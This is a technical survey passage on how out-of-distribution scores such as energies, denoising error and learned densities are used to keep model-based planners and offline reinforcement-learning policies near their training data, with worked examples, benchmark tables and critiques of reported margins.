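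## Adding the score to a planner's objective

At decision time, the most direct use of an OOD score is to subtract it from the predicted reward. With $\lambda$ as the penalty weight, Boney and colleagues plan by solving

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H}} \; \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H} \big[\, r(s_\tau,a_\tau) - \lambda\, E(s_\tau,a_\tau,s_{\tau+1}) \,\big] \quad \text{with} \quad s_{\tau+1} = \hat f(s_\tau,a_\tau).$$

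In CEM, the energy penalty changes only how the planner ranks the sampled action sequences. The planner subtracts $\lambda$ times the total energy of each sequence's imagined transitions from that sequence's predicted return.

Suppose the planner has three candidates. The last three columns show their penalised values at different weights.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Total energy | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
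|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 99 | 96 | **90** |
| B | 130 | 10 | 125 | **110** | 80 |
| C | 180 | 70 | **145** | 40 | −170 |

The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of energy. The planner chooses plan C until $\lambda$ reaches $(180-130)/(70-10) = 0.83$, then plan B until $\lambda$ reaches $(130-100)/(10-2) = 3.75$, and plan A above that. At $\lambda = 2$, a transition with a tenth of the density lowers the plan's score by an extra $2\ln 10 = 4.6$ points.

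Whether the penalty helps depends on the true returns, which do not affect the objective. If C would actually earn 40 while the other predictions are right, any weight between 0.83 and 3.75 gives the best choice. If C's unfamiliar states are harmless and it would earn 180, every weight above 0.83 loses at least 50 points.

A weighted sum of reward and energy also rules out some reasonable compromises. A plan with reward 115 and energy 8 scores below B at any weight under 7.5 and below A at any weight over 2.5, so the planner never picks it. It would pick this plan if it instead maximized reward with total energy capped at 9. The sum also treats one transition with energy 20 the same as twenty transitions with energy 1, although a single very unfamiliar step can invalidate every prediction after it.

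### From denoising error to energy

The first penalty in this line of work was a denoising error. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) trained a network $g$ to remove noise from short windows $x$ of recorded observations and actions. They expected the denoiser to alter unfamiliar windows more, so their planner subtracted $\lambda\lVert g(x)-x\rVert^2$ from the objective for each window of the plan.

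One demonstration of the penalty used a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. A network learned the reactor's behaviour from about half a million steps under a conventional controller. A gradient-based planner then chose 300 steps of valve settings, covering 30 hours, to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. Without the penalty, the planned settings jumped abruptly, the network's predictions diverged from the simulated reactor's behaviour, and the pressure exceeded its limit. With the penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under the conventional controller.

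Denoising error, however, reflects how steep the log-density is, whereas an energy reflects how low it is. For a single round Gaussian cluster, both give the same ranking, because the squared steepness and the energy both grow with the squared distance from the mean. For separate clusters, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the recordings contain only speeds of 0 and 4 m/s, equally often, and the noise has width 0.5.

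| Speed | Ideal denoiser's output | Squared error | Energy above that of a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s (recorded) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m/s | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 m/s | 2 | 0 | 7.3 |

At 2 m/s, the two clusters affect the denoiser equally in opposite directions, so it returns the input unchanged. A CEM planner with this penalty would therefore not penalize 2 m/s, even though it is the speed between the clusters with the least data.

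A gradient planner can avoid the problem by holding $g(x)$ constant when it differentiates the penalty. The correction is then proportional to $g(x)-x$, which points towards denser regions. Boney and colleagues found no benefit from this and used the plain penalty. They recognised that a planner might exploit flaws in a density model just as it exploits flaws in a dynamics model, but argued that a denoiser is safe because it learns the gradient of the log-density. That argument applies only to planners that use $g(x)-x$ as a direction, which excludes CEM and gradient planners that use the plain penalty.

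In their later energy paper, Boney and colleagues replaced the denoising error with the energy from a DEEN. They tested this energy on Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, with an ensemble of dynamics models already trained for 300 episodes.

| Planner | Return (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| CEM, no penalty | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| CEM, denoising error | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam, no penalty | failed |
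| Adam, denoising error | 12,796 ± 2,716 |
| CEM, energy | 13,052 ± 2,814 |

The energy penalty raised the average return by 19%. The baseline comes from three trained ensembles with five episodes each. If the energy result comes from the same number of each, and all the episodes were independent, the gain of about 2,100 would be twice its standard error. Episodes that share an ensemble are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that. Energy beat denoising error by only 85 points, which could easily be chance. The clearest effect is on Adam, which drove the simulator into unstable states without a penalty but beat unpenalised CEM once a penalty was added.

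Neither penalty improved planning with the pretrained ensembles on Cartpole, Reacher or Pusher. Boney and colleagues attribute this to the small number of action dimensions. But the environment table in the denoising paper lists seven action dimensions for Reacher and Pusher and only six for Half-cheetah, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The same paper better explains the result for Cartpole, which has one action dimension, by noting that the model was already accurate after a few episodes and the planner stayed within the data, so there was nothing to correct.

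The energy penalty also helped robots learn from scratch with a single dynamics model. With it, Half-cheetah ran well after 20,000 steps, or 16.6 minutes of experience, and a four-legged robot walked reasonably well after 3.3 minutes. Part of the lead over the ensemble method came from extra training. The denoising paper trained its dynamics model for many more passes over the data after each episode, and this alone brought a single model without the penalty almost level with the ensemble.

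With more experience, the unpenalised ensemble overtook both methods on Half-cheetah. Both papers suggest that the two methods fell behind because they explored too little, since a robot that avoids unfamiliar states gathers little data about them. Offline planning doesn't have this problem, because the robot's experience never feeds back into training.

### Following the score gradient

Suh and colleagues trained a network to output the score gradient directly, so their planner has a direction of correction but no energy to subtract. Their method, score-guided planning (SGP), maximises reward plus a weighted log-density of each imagined state and action. The score gradient gives a direction in which to move a state, but a planner can change only the actions. The chain rule converts one into the other:

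$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_j}\sum_{\tau} \log p_\sigma(s_\tau,a_\tau) = \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(s_j,a_j)}{\partial a_j} + \sum_{\tau > j} \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(s_\tau,a_\tau)}{\partial s_\tau}\,\frac{\partial s_\tau}{\partial a_j}.$$

The last factor is the sensitivity of a later state to action $a_j$, which comes from differentiating the dynamics model.

For the robot whose recorded speeds have mean 2 m/s and standard deviation 0.5 m/s, the score gradient is $-4(x-2)$, ignoring the density of the actions. The robot starts at 2 m/s, each action adds directly to its speed, and the current plan is to add 1 m/s twice. The imagined speeds are therefore 3 and 4 m/s, with score gradients −4 and −8. The first action affects both speeds, so its derivative is −12, while the second affects only the final speed, so its derivative is −8. If each step earns 5 points per m/s, the reward adds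 +10 and +5 to these derivatives. With a weight of 1 on the score, the totals are −2 and −3, so the planner's next update reduces both accelerations. After further updates, the planner settles at 3.25 m/s on both steps, where the reward and score gradients cancel.

One round of SGP works as follows:

1. Run the current actions through the dynamics model.
2. Compute the score gradient at every imagined state and action, and hold these values constant.
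3. Multiply each score gradient by the state or action it belongs to, and add up the products.
4. Multiply this sum by the penalty weight, add the reward, and backpropagate the total to the actions.
5. Update the actions with Adam. After a set number of rounds, lower the noise level.

The sum in step 3 is not a log-density, and its value means nothing. Its derivative with respect to each action is nevertheless the one in the formula, so ordinary automatic differentiation can do the rest. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts the gradient of the objective, which would minimise it. The sign should be positive.)

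In the cart-pole task, the planner must move a cart to swing a hanging pole upright over a horizon of 60 steps. The dynamics model was trained on a million samples from a bounded part of the state space. Without a penalty, the plan left that region and the swing-up failed on the true system. With SGP, the plan stayed inside the region and the swing-up succeeded, at a lower true cost than with the planners that penalised ensemble disagreement. SGP also converged much faster than CEM, but the CEM baseline sampled only ten sequences per round and kept four, which put it at a disadvantage.

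D4RL is a standard collection of offline datasets. The table averages Suh and colleagues' results over three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 100 is expert performance. Imitation copies the recorded actions, and CQL is an offline method without a dynamics model.

| Data | SGP | MOPO | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 19.7 | 20.2 | 4.5 | 17.7 |
| Medium-quality behaviour | 47.8 | 29.4 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
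| Medium and expert behaviour | 91.3 | 43.9 | 71.7 | 101.9 |

SGP beat MOPO, which penalises uncertainty estimated from an ensemble, on seven of the nine datasets. The pattern of results suggests that SGP's advantage doesn't come only from avoiding model error. When the data come from a good controller, staying close to them is a form of imitation, and Suh and colleagues point out that SGP without a reward becomes an imitation method. On random data, where imitation helps little, SGP and MOPO performed similarly. MOPO also trains a policy instead of planning at each step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the OOD score.

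The pixel experiment tested planning in a much larger search space. The observation was a 32 × 32 image of a dot, and each action was also a 32 × 32 image, which the environment averaged into a two-dimensional movement. A 15-step plan therefore contained 15,360 numbers.

| Planner | Cost predicted by the plan | Cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| SGP | 88 | 125 |
| Gradients, no penalty | 0.8 | 1,862 |
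| Gradients, ensemble disagreement | 4,032 | 1,380 |
| CEM, ensemble disagreement | 2,245 | 2,902 |

The unpenalised planner severely exploited its model. It planned unrealistic images that scored almost perfectly under the cost function, but the real cost was over 2,000 times higher than predicted. The ensemble planners, by contrast, never found a plan that scored well. The dot simply moves by the commanded amount, so the experiment demonstrates search over many variables but not control of complicated dynamics.

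On a real robot, Suh and colleagues recorded about 100 demonstrations of pushing a box, only 750 transitions in total. The model predicted the positions of markers fixed to the box. Without a penalty, the predicted markers drifted apart, which is impossible on a rigid box. The score gradient pulled them back into their fixed arrangement, although nobody had programmed that constraint. Over five trials per goal, adding the penalty reduced the average final cost from 51.2 to 8.9 for the left goal, from 35.9 to 7.7 for the centre and from 61.4 to 9.1 for the right. The experiment compared the method only with the same planner without a penalty.

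A further test shows when density has an advantage over disagreement. A simulated point moves as commanded, except in a pit where it gets stuck, and the data contain nothing from inside the pit. All the networks in an ensemble learned the simple rule from outside and predicted the same motion inside, so disagreement was low and the planner sent the point into the pit, where it got stuck. SGP steered the point around the pit. If the pit had been ordinary ground, the ensemble would have found the shorter route.

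SGP takes one to two seconds per iteration of model-predictive control, which Suh and colleagues consider too slow for real-time use. More recent gradient planners can use the same form of objective with a different uncertainty measure. *Dream-MPC*, for example, subtracts an estimate of epistemic uncertainty from the predicted return and starts its search from a learned policy.

### Generating plans from a model of the data

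A planner can also use an energy model to generate the plan itself. Du, Lin and Mordatch (2019), in *Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, trained an energy $E(s_t,s_{t+1})$ on pairs of successive states, without actions. Given a start $s_1$ and a goal $g$, their planner samples a whole path of states from

$$p(s_2,\dots,s_T \mid s_1,g) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} E(s_t,s_{t+1}) - \lVert s_T-g\rVert^2\Big).$$

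An inverse dynamics model then supplies the action that leads from each state to the next. The planner never searches over actions, so it cannot exploit a forward model's errors by choosing strange action sequences.

When both methods trained on 100,000 random transitions, this planner did slightly better than an ordinary dynamics network on two simple tasks, moving a particle and reaching with a two-joint arm, and slightly worse in a maze. When they learned while acting, its lead on the particle task was far larger, with a score of −20 against the ordinary network's −851, where 0 would be perfect. Most of that gap may come from training rather than planning. In a test with a simulated seven-joint arm, training on highly repetitive data in sequence lowered the energy model's score by 676 points and the ordinary network's by 7,797. Most of the experiments used the true inverse dynamics, though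 a learned version worked well on the arm.

The energy in this method has almost the opposite effect of an OOD penalty. Du and colleagues execute each plan until the observed states diverge from it, then train only on transitions up to that point. Energies in unvisited regions are therefore arbitrary and change during training. When such a region has low energy, the planner plans toward it. This helps exploration. Without any goal, the seven-joint arm covered its workspace with less than a hundredth of the transitions that random actions needed. But the same energy would be useless for keeping an offline planner near its data.

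Boney and colleagues decided against sampling plans from an energy model because doing so at every step takes too much computation. Recent methods reduce this computation by training a generator of plausible plans in advance. *LeFlow* (2026) trains a flow on paths through the latent space of a frozen world model, generates candidate paths from it and reranks them. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) addresses failures of ordinary action search on small datasets recorded from people. It searches over the random noise that a learned policy turns into actions, so every candidate is one the policy could produce. Neither approach needs a penalty weight to keep candidates plausible, but both depend on how well the generator fits the data.

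### Scoring driving plans by expert behaviour

In driving, a density can cover much of what a reward function would otherwise have to specify. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, trained a flow on 25 hours of expert driving in a simulator. Given the laser scan, recent positions and traffic light, it assigns a density $q(s \mid \text{scene})$ to any path over the next four seconds. The planner then chooses

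$$s^* = \arg\max_s \; \log q(s\mid\text{scene}) + \log p(\text{goal}\mid s).$$

Some versions of this penalised objective have an implicit weight to tune. If the goal term is a Gaussian with variance $\epsilon$ around a waypoint, its logarithm is $-\lVert s_T - g\rVert^2/2\epsilon$ plus a constant. Doubling $\epsilon$ halves the influence of the goal, which has the same effect as doubling the weight on the density.

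The six versions of the planner completed 84 to 100% of their trips when tested with other traffic in a town absent from the training data. A model-based planner with the same inputs and a hand-designed reward completed 48%. The best earlier imitation method completed 66%, though it used camera images instead of laser scans.

Rhinehart and colleagues also gave the planner bad goals. When every waypoint was on the wrong side of the road and $\epsilon$ was larger, the planner completed all ten trips in the training town and seven of ten in the new one, and spent at most 3.2% of the time in the wrong lane. When half the waypoints were decoys, it completed seven trips in the training town and five in the new one. A penalty for potholes, added only at test time, reduced the number hit in the training town from 177 to 10 out of 230. The car avoided them by driving closer to the centre line and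 sometimes crossing it, so the density term made unusual driving less likely but did not rule it out.

A low density here means that an expert would be unlikely to drive that way, not that a dynamics model is wrong. The density is also conditional on the scene, and a network can assign a high density to a bad path in a scene unlike any in its training data. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) addresses this with an ensemble of densities. Its method, robust imitative planning, ranks each plan by its lowest log-density among the networks, or by the average. Suppose three networks give one path log-densities of −1, −2 and −30, and another path −6, −7 and −6. A planner using only the first network would choose the first path. Both ensemble rules choose the second, because the third network gives the first path a very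 low log-density.

They trained on one simulated town and tested on road layouts missing from it.

| Ranking rule | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single density | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Highest of the ensemble | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average of the ensemble | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Lowest of the ensemble | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Taking the most optimistic network did worst at roundabouts, so having several networks is not enough. For each method, Filos and colleagues also examined its estimates from four seconds before each of 50 crashes. The variance of the log-density across the ensemble gave useful warning, but the single network's negative log-density did not. Even the best rule failed on most roundabout trips, and they propose handing control to a human driver in such cases when the variance is high.

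### Reconstruction error in planning from images

Planners for latent world models usually have no OOD term. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which CEM ranks plans only by their predicted distance to the goal. In one such search that Pham and Bera traced on a block-pushing task, CEM found a plan with a predicted distance of 4.40, below the expert plan's 4.75, but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's.

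The paper's remedy starts from actions proposed by a network trained on recorded behaviour, refines them with gradients, clips them to the allowed range and adds a second check on whether the final state matches the goal. It does not use an OOD score. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, but the gain has several possible causes because the method also received a numerical description of the goal state, which the CEM baseline did not use.

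Jing and Boularias added their VAE's reconstruction error to the goal distance in DINO-WM, a world model that predicts features from DINOv2, a pretrained image network. The combined method, WM-VAE, scores only predicted states, so it cannot detect an unusual action that leads to a familiar-looking prediction.

The simulated tasks were to push a pile of small particles, push a rope and rearrange a cloth. Jing and Boularias kept the training sets small, between 100 and 1,000 random trajectories, to make the world model imperfect. They measured the distance between the final and goal arrangements of the particles that make up each scene, averaged over five scenes per task, so lower is better.

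| Task | No penalty (DINO-WM) | Weight 0.125 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.375 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | **0.362** | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | **1.014** | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | **5.372** | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The headline results, shown in bold, are reductions of 7%, 27% and 42%. Each comes from the best of four weights tested on the same five scenes, so the optimizer's curse applies to these results as well as to plans. Even if all four weights were equally good, the best-scoring one would look about one standard deviation better than it is.

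The cloth results suggest that this noise is large, because the error falls to 5.4, rises to 8.2 and falls again to 6.1 as the weight increases in equal steps. Jing and Boularias suggest that a heavy penalty outweighs the goal and makes CEM erratic, but this would not explain why the largest weight gave a lower error than the one before it. Chance differences among the five scenes are a simpler explanation, but the paper reports no spread with which to test it.

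On average over the four non-zero weights, rather than at the best one, the penalty reduced the error by 2% for particles, 17% for rope and 27% for cloth. Eleven of the twelve penalised results are better than the unpenalised one for the same task, though all four comparisons within a task share one baseline. A real benefit is therefore plausible for rope and cloth, but it is probably smaller than the headline figures. The experiments also measured only the final outcome. They did not test whether the reconstruction error separated good plans from bad ones, and Tian and colleagues found that such scores barely do.

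## Penalising and cutting off imagined rollouts during policy training

A planner uses the OOD score every time it chooses an action. The score can also be used while a policy trains on imagined rollouts, to decide which imagined steps enter the training data and what reward they carry. The finished policy runs fast because it needs neither the search nor the score, but without the score, unfamiliar states go undetected. Errors also last longer than in planning, because a planner discards its rollouts after each decision, while a false prediction in the training data can change how the policy behaves everywhere.

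### The rollout loop

Most of the methods below build on MBPO, which trains a policy on short imagined rollouts and has no OOD score of its own. Besides the policy $\pi$, MBPO trains a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. With an OOD score added, the program repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded states.
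2. In each state, let the policy choose an action and the dynamics model predict the reward and next state.
3. Compute the OOD score of the step.
4. Depending on the score, keep the step as it is, lower its reward or end the rollout.
5. Store the step if it was kept, and continue from the predicted state up to a maximum length.
6. Update $Q$ and the policy on a mixture of stored and recorded steps.

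The update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

Only the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from the stored step. Bootstrapping uses $Q$'s own estimate at $s'$ for the rest of the return. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher $Q$.

Tumay and colleagues generate 10,000 rollouts of three or five steps after every 1,000 updates. Each update trains the policy on 256 steps, of which about 13 (5%) are recorded and the rest are predicted.

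### Penalising the reward

GORMPO keeps every imagined step but subtracts $\lambda \tanh(\max(\tau - \log p,\, 0))$ from the step's predicted reward, where $\tau$ is the log-density threshold. The table shows the penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm.

| Log-density below threshold | Density relative to threshold | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1 | 0 |
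| 0.5 nats | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 1 nat | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 2 nats | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 3 nats | 0.05 | 0.995 |
| 10 nats | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

The penalty works almost like a switch, because it is practically flat from three nats below the threshold. A step 300 nats below gets practically the same penalty as one 3 nats below, so the policy gains almost nothing by moving partway back. Three nats is also a small difference in log-density when the data have many dimensions. GORMPO's density for the simulated running robot covers 23 numbers. If the data were Gaussian, the log-densities of the recorded steps alone would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{23/2} = 3.4$ nats.

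Tumay and colleagues chose a bounded function because different density estimators produce scores on very different scales. A linear penalty could subtract thousands of points for a single step, and on their medical data it led to worse policies than $\tanh$ did. But a bounded penalty subtracts at most its weight, $\lambda$, per step, so the policy will still take an unfamiliar step whenever that step is predicted to add more than $\lambda$ in extra return. Their tuned weights for the simulated robots range from 0.05 to 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = 2$ and rewards of at most 1, GORMPO's theorem would require a weight of 198, so its guarantee does not cover the penalties they used.

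Saturation can also hide an uninformative score. On the hopping robot, the diffusion model's log-densities were so low that the penalty stayed near 1. Tumay and colleagues suggest that this pessimism may have helped the policy. The penalty makes imagined steps less attractive than recorded ones, but because it is nearly constant, it cannot make the policy prefer one imagined step over another. The result is therefore weak evidence that the density estimate is useful.

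Penalising every unfamiliar step also discourages useful ones. Wang and colleagues lower the value of an unfamiliar action only if the predicted next state is also unfamiliar, or is worth less than the state reached by the best familiar action.

### Cutting the rollout

A penalised step stays in the training data, and the rollout continues from a state that may be impossible. Truncation removes the doubtful step and everything after it. MoMo, the method that Srinivasan and Knottenbelt built on their Morse network, multiplies the network's certainties along the rollout,

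$$P_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} M_\psi(s_i,a_i),$$

and stops when $P_t$ falls below a threshold. It checks each action before running the dynamics model, so the step that crosses the threshold never enters the training data.

If every step has certainty 0.95, the product falls below 0.5 at step 14. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt use much stricter thresholds, 0.95 for the walking and running robots and 0.98 for a simulated hand. With a threshold of 0.95, the same rollout ends at its second step. A rollout with certainty 0.99 per step ends at step 6, and one with 0.999 at step 52. Since the energy is $-\log M_\psi$, this threshold caps the rollout's total energy at $-\ln 0.95 = 0.051$. Many slightly unfamiliar steps can together exceed this cap, as can a single step with certainty 0.94.

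MoMo also uses the certainty in the value target, which becomes

$$y = r + \gamma\,\big[Q(s',a') + \log M_\psi(s',a')\big],$$

and it adds $\log M_\psi$ to the quantity that the policy maximises. An action with certainty 0.5 thus loses 0.69 points in each place. These terms account for much of MoMo's performance. On the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, the full method averages 80.9. A version without imagined rollouts averages 73.1, so the rollouts add about eight points. If the term in the value target is removed but the rollouts stay, the average falls to 70.7. Truncated rollouts without that term therefore did worse than no rollouts with it.

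Loosening the threshold below 0.95 lowered the scores on the datasets tested, while tightening it to 0.98 changed little. MoMo needs only one dynamics model.

### Combining a cut with a penalty

MC-ETM, the energy-based method of Fang and colleagues, cuts rollouts where the energy is high and penalises disagreement elsewhere. It trains five energy-based dynamics models and draws ten next states from each. For model $i$, it averages the values of these next states, counting any state with energy above a threshold $\delta$ as zero:

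$$\bar q_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}\big[E(s,a,s'_{ij}) \le \delta\big]\; Q\big(s'_{ij}, \pi(s'_{ij})\big).$$

The target is then

$$y = r - \lambda\, \mathrm{std}_i(\bar q_i) + \gamma\, \mathrm{mean}_i(\bar q_i).$$

Because the penalty compares values instead of predicted states, a disagreement about the next state does not increase the penalty if it doesn't affect the return.

Suppose for brevity that there are three models with averages of 200, 210 and 190, and that the reward is 2, $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The standard deviation is 8.2, which gives a target of 188. If half of the third model's samples exceed the energy threshold, its average drops to 95. The mean falls to 168, the standard deviation rises to 52, and the target falls to 91. A partial cut thus lowers the target both by reducing the mean and by increasing disagreement between the models.

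Fang and colleagues bound the loss relative to the best policy $\pi^*$. Let $U_\delta$ be the set of states and actions for which even the lowest-energy next state exceeds $\delta$, and let $u(s,a)$ be the standard deviation in the target. They assume that outside $U_\delta$ the dynamics model shifts the value target by at most $\beta u(s,a)$. Write $D$ for the expected discounted sum of $u$ over the steps that $\pi^*$ takes outside $U_\delta$, and $p_U$ for the probability that $\pi^*$ ever enters $U_\delta$. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

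$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\hat\pi) \le 2\beta D + \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, p_U.$$

The first term covers model error inside the trusted region, and the second covers what may be lost by cutting rollouts off. This approach is attractive because disagreement has to be reliable only where the energy is low, whereas MOBILE's theory requires it to be reliable everywhere.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of the probability is 200. If the best policy leaves the trusted region in one episode out of ten, the second term allows a loss of 20. If it leaves in every episode, the term reaches 200, which is the whole range of possible returns, so the bound is vacuous. This might happen when a cheetah has to jump after training on recordings of running.

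The proof also subtracts the largest possible return outside the trusted region, while the algorithm only sets the future value to zero. Zero is a cautious estimate if future returns are positive, as they usually are for a robot rewarded for moving forward. But if a task deducts one point per step until the robot reaches a goal, and the true future return is −50, zero is 50 points too high, and the policy would learn to leave the data to avoid the deductions. MOReL, an earlier method that truncates rollouts based on ensemble disagreement, often avoids this by adding a large negative reward at the cutoff.

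An ablation on the three medium-quality datasets shows how much each part of MC-ETM contributes.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full MC-ETM | 92.2 |
| Ordinary negatives in energy training | 85.3 |
| No energy cut | 85.5 |
| No disagreement penalty | 63.4 |

Removing the disagreement penalty lowers performance by 29 points, and removing the energy cut lowers it by 7. The reduced versions may have done worse because their settings were chosen for the full method, but the ensemble disagreement penalty clearly contributes more than the energy cut. Fang and colleagues conclude that the policy still exploits errors in ambiguous regions that the cut does not remove.

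### How much the benchmark margins mean

Across the twelve D4RL datasets, MC-ETM averages 80.8, compared with 80.0 for the ensemble method MOBILE. MC-ETM scores higher on nine of the twelve, but nearly half of its total lead comes from one dataset, the medium-quality recordings of the walking robot.

Random variation between training runs probably does not explain the gap. Fang and colleagues ran five seeds per dataset, and the spread they report implies a standard error of about 0.2 for MC-ETM's average. Differences in set-up are a bigger concern, because they copied MOBILE's scores from its own paper and tuned MC-ETM's penalty weight and energy threshold separately for each dataset. Such tuning can inflate MC-ETM's scores through the optimizer's curse.

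Srinivasan and Knottenbelt report a larger lead for MoMo over MOBILE, 1.9 points, but their table appears to mix up two columns. It gives MOBILE 103.4 and 112.2 on two datasets where Fang and colleagues list 112.6 and 115.2, and it shows the higher pair under a different method, ARMOR. With the higher figures for MOBILE, the lead is 0.9 points.

Published scores for the same baseline differ between papers by far more than one point. MOPO averages 70.3 in Fang and colleagues' table and 44.0 in Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's, for datasets with the same names. A one-point margin between papers therefore supports the claim that these methods are competitive with a good ensemble, but not that a density-style score is better.

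Fang and colleagues reran one competing method, EMPO, a policy-training method that Chen and colleagues built on their energy-based transition model. With the official code and settings, EMPO averaged 35.3, far below its published results, which Fang and colleagues call severely questionable. A competitor's failed rerun can have innocent causes, such as a changed software version, but EMPO's published scores are not reliable evidence until someone reproduces them.

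The energy-based transition model probably didn't cause EMPO's low scores. On the three medium-quality datasets, the rerun of EMPO averaged 36.5, while MC-ETM with ordinary negatives, which uses the same kind of transition model, averaged 85.3. EMPO penalises only the spread of the predicted states. A policy can evidently be poor despite accurate predictions if the penalty or another part of the policy training is wrong.

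### Scoring the recent trajectory

A rollout can go wrong through steps that each look normal. If a walking robot's body sinks by a millimetre at every imagined step, each step may lie within the usual variation, even though no recording contains eight such steps in a row. Kim and Sreenath (2026) therefore score the last eight transitions together in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

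IDI trains an encoder that turns each window of eight transitions into 64 numbers. Training pulls together windows from nearby moments of the same recording and pushes apart windows from different recordings. The out-of-distribution score is the average distance from a new window to the ten nearest recorded windows in this learned space. If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of recorded windows' scores, IDI discards the newest step and ends the rollout.

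By construction, 5% of recorded windows fail this test. If successive checks were independent, only 60% of flawless ten-step rollouts would pass all ten. The windows overlap, so the true share should be higher, but the rule still cuts off some good rollouts.

Each rollout starts with seven recorded transitions as its history, so the window includes some recorded transitions until the eighth imagined step. Accepted rollouts averaged 6.2 steps for the running robot, 4.8 for the hopping robot and 3.7 for the walking robot. The score therefore typically measured how well a few imagined steps continued a real recording.

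Kim and Sreenath tested IDI with only 100 of 1,000 recorded episodes, a setting where extra data should help most. All versions in the table use the same underlying policy-training method, which also keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour.

| Recorded episodes and rollout rule | Running | Hopping | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, no rollouts | 93.2 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| 100, no rollouts | 67.4 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
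| 100, always 5 steps | 84.6 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
| 100, always 10 steps | 78.9 | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| 100, cut by ensemble disagreement | 86.4 | 81.7 | 77.8 |
| 100, cut by IDI | 88.1 | 85.4 | 81.9 |

Most of the gain comes from using rollouts of a sensible length. Fixed five-step rollouts add 17 points on average, cutting rollouts off based on disagreement adds another 2, and IDI adds 3 more. With five seeds per robot, IDI's lead over disagreement is between 1.2 and 2.4 standard errors. The advantage is probably real but modest, since IDI leads on all three robots and both methods' thresholds came from the same set of percentiles.

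The returns are better evidence for IDI than the detection results, though the detection results look more dramatic. On the running robot, IDI's score identified high-error rollout steps with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.63 for ensemble disagreement. But the error here is accumulated error, which grew from about 0.03 to 0.14 over ten steps, whereas disagreement estimates the uncertainty of the current prediction. Any quantity that rises with rollout length would do well on this test, including a plain step counter, which Kim and Sreenath did not include. The returns do allow that comparison, because cutting rollouts at a fixed length relies only on the step count, and IDI beat the best fixed length by 3.5 to 6.7 points.

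### States whose values are never trained

Ending a rollout can cause errors in the learned values even when every prediction in it is correct, because the target for the last step uses the estimated value of the state where the rollout stopped. If no stored step starts from that state, training never corrects that estimate.

Suppose the recordings cover positions from 0 to 10 m along a track, the robot can move at most 1 m per step, and rollouts last five steps. Positions between 14 and 15 m are reachable only on the fifth step, so they appear in the training data as next states but never as starting points. If the value network outputs 50 at 14.5 m where the true value is 10, no training target corrects the error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the overestimate of 40 raises the value target at the preceding step by 39.6, and at earlier steps by only slightly less, so the policy learns to head for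 14.5 m.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier.

One experiment separated this problem from model error by replacing the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. MOBILE's average over nine D4RL datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5, whereas it should have risen if model error were the only problem. With perfect dynamics, the models' predictions do not differ, so the penalty is zero. The penalties in MOPO and MOReL are also zero, so all three methods reduce to the same unpenalised loop.

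In a smaller experiment, Sims and colleagues traced the cause to incorrect values at edge-of-reach states. A point moves in a plane by exactly the commanded amount, and rollouts last 10 steps, compared with 30 for a full episode. Training with the true dynamics improved the policy at first, but the values then grew without limit, and the final policy moved the point toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Training succeeded when the researchers inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of states.

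They also found evidence of the problem with learned dynamics. Without a penalty, values for the walking robot exceeded $10^{10}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, exploiting the model could produce such values only if the model predicted rewards of about $10^8$ per step, but its predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

A higher benchmark return doesn't by itself show that an OOD score detects model error well, because a penalty can also raise the return by keeping the policy away from states with untrained values. Sims and colleagues argue that earlier methods succeeded largely by accident in this way, since disagreement tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are also more common. The link is loose, however, as MOPO's penalty correlated with the uncertainty in the values at only 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets.

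### What this means for density-based cuts

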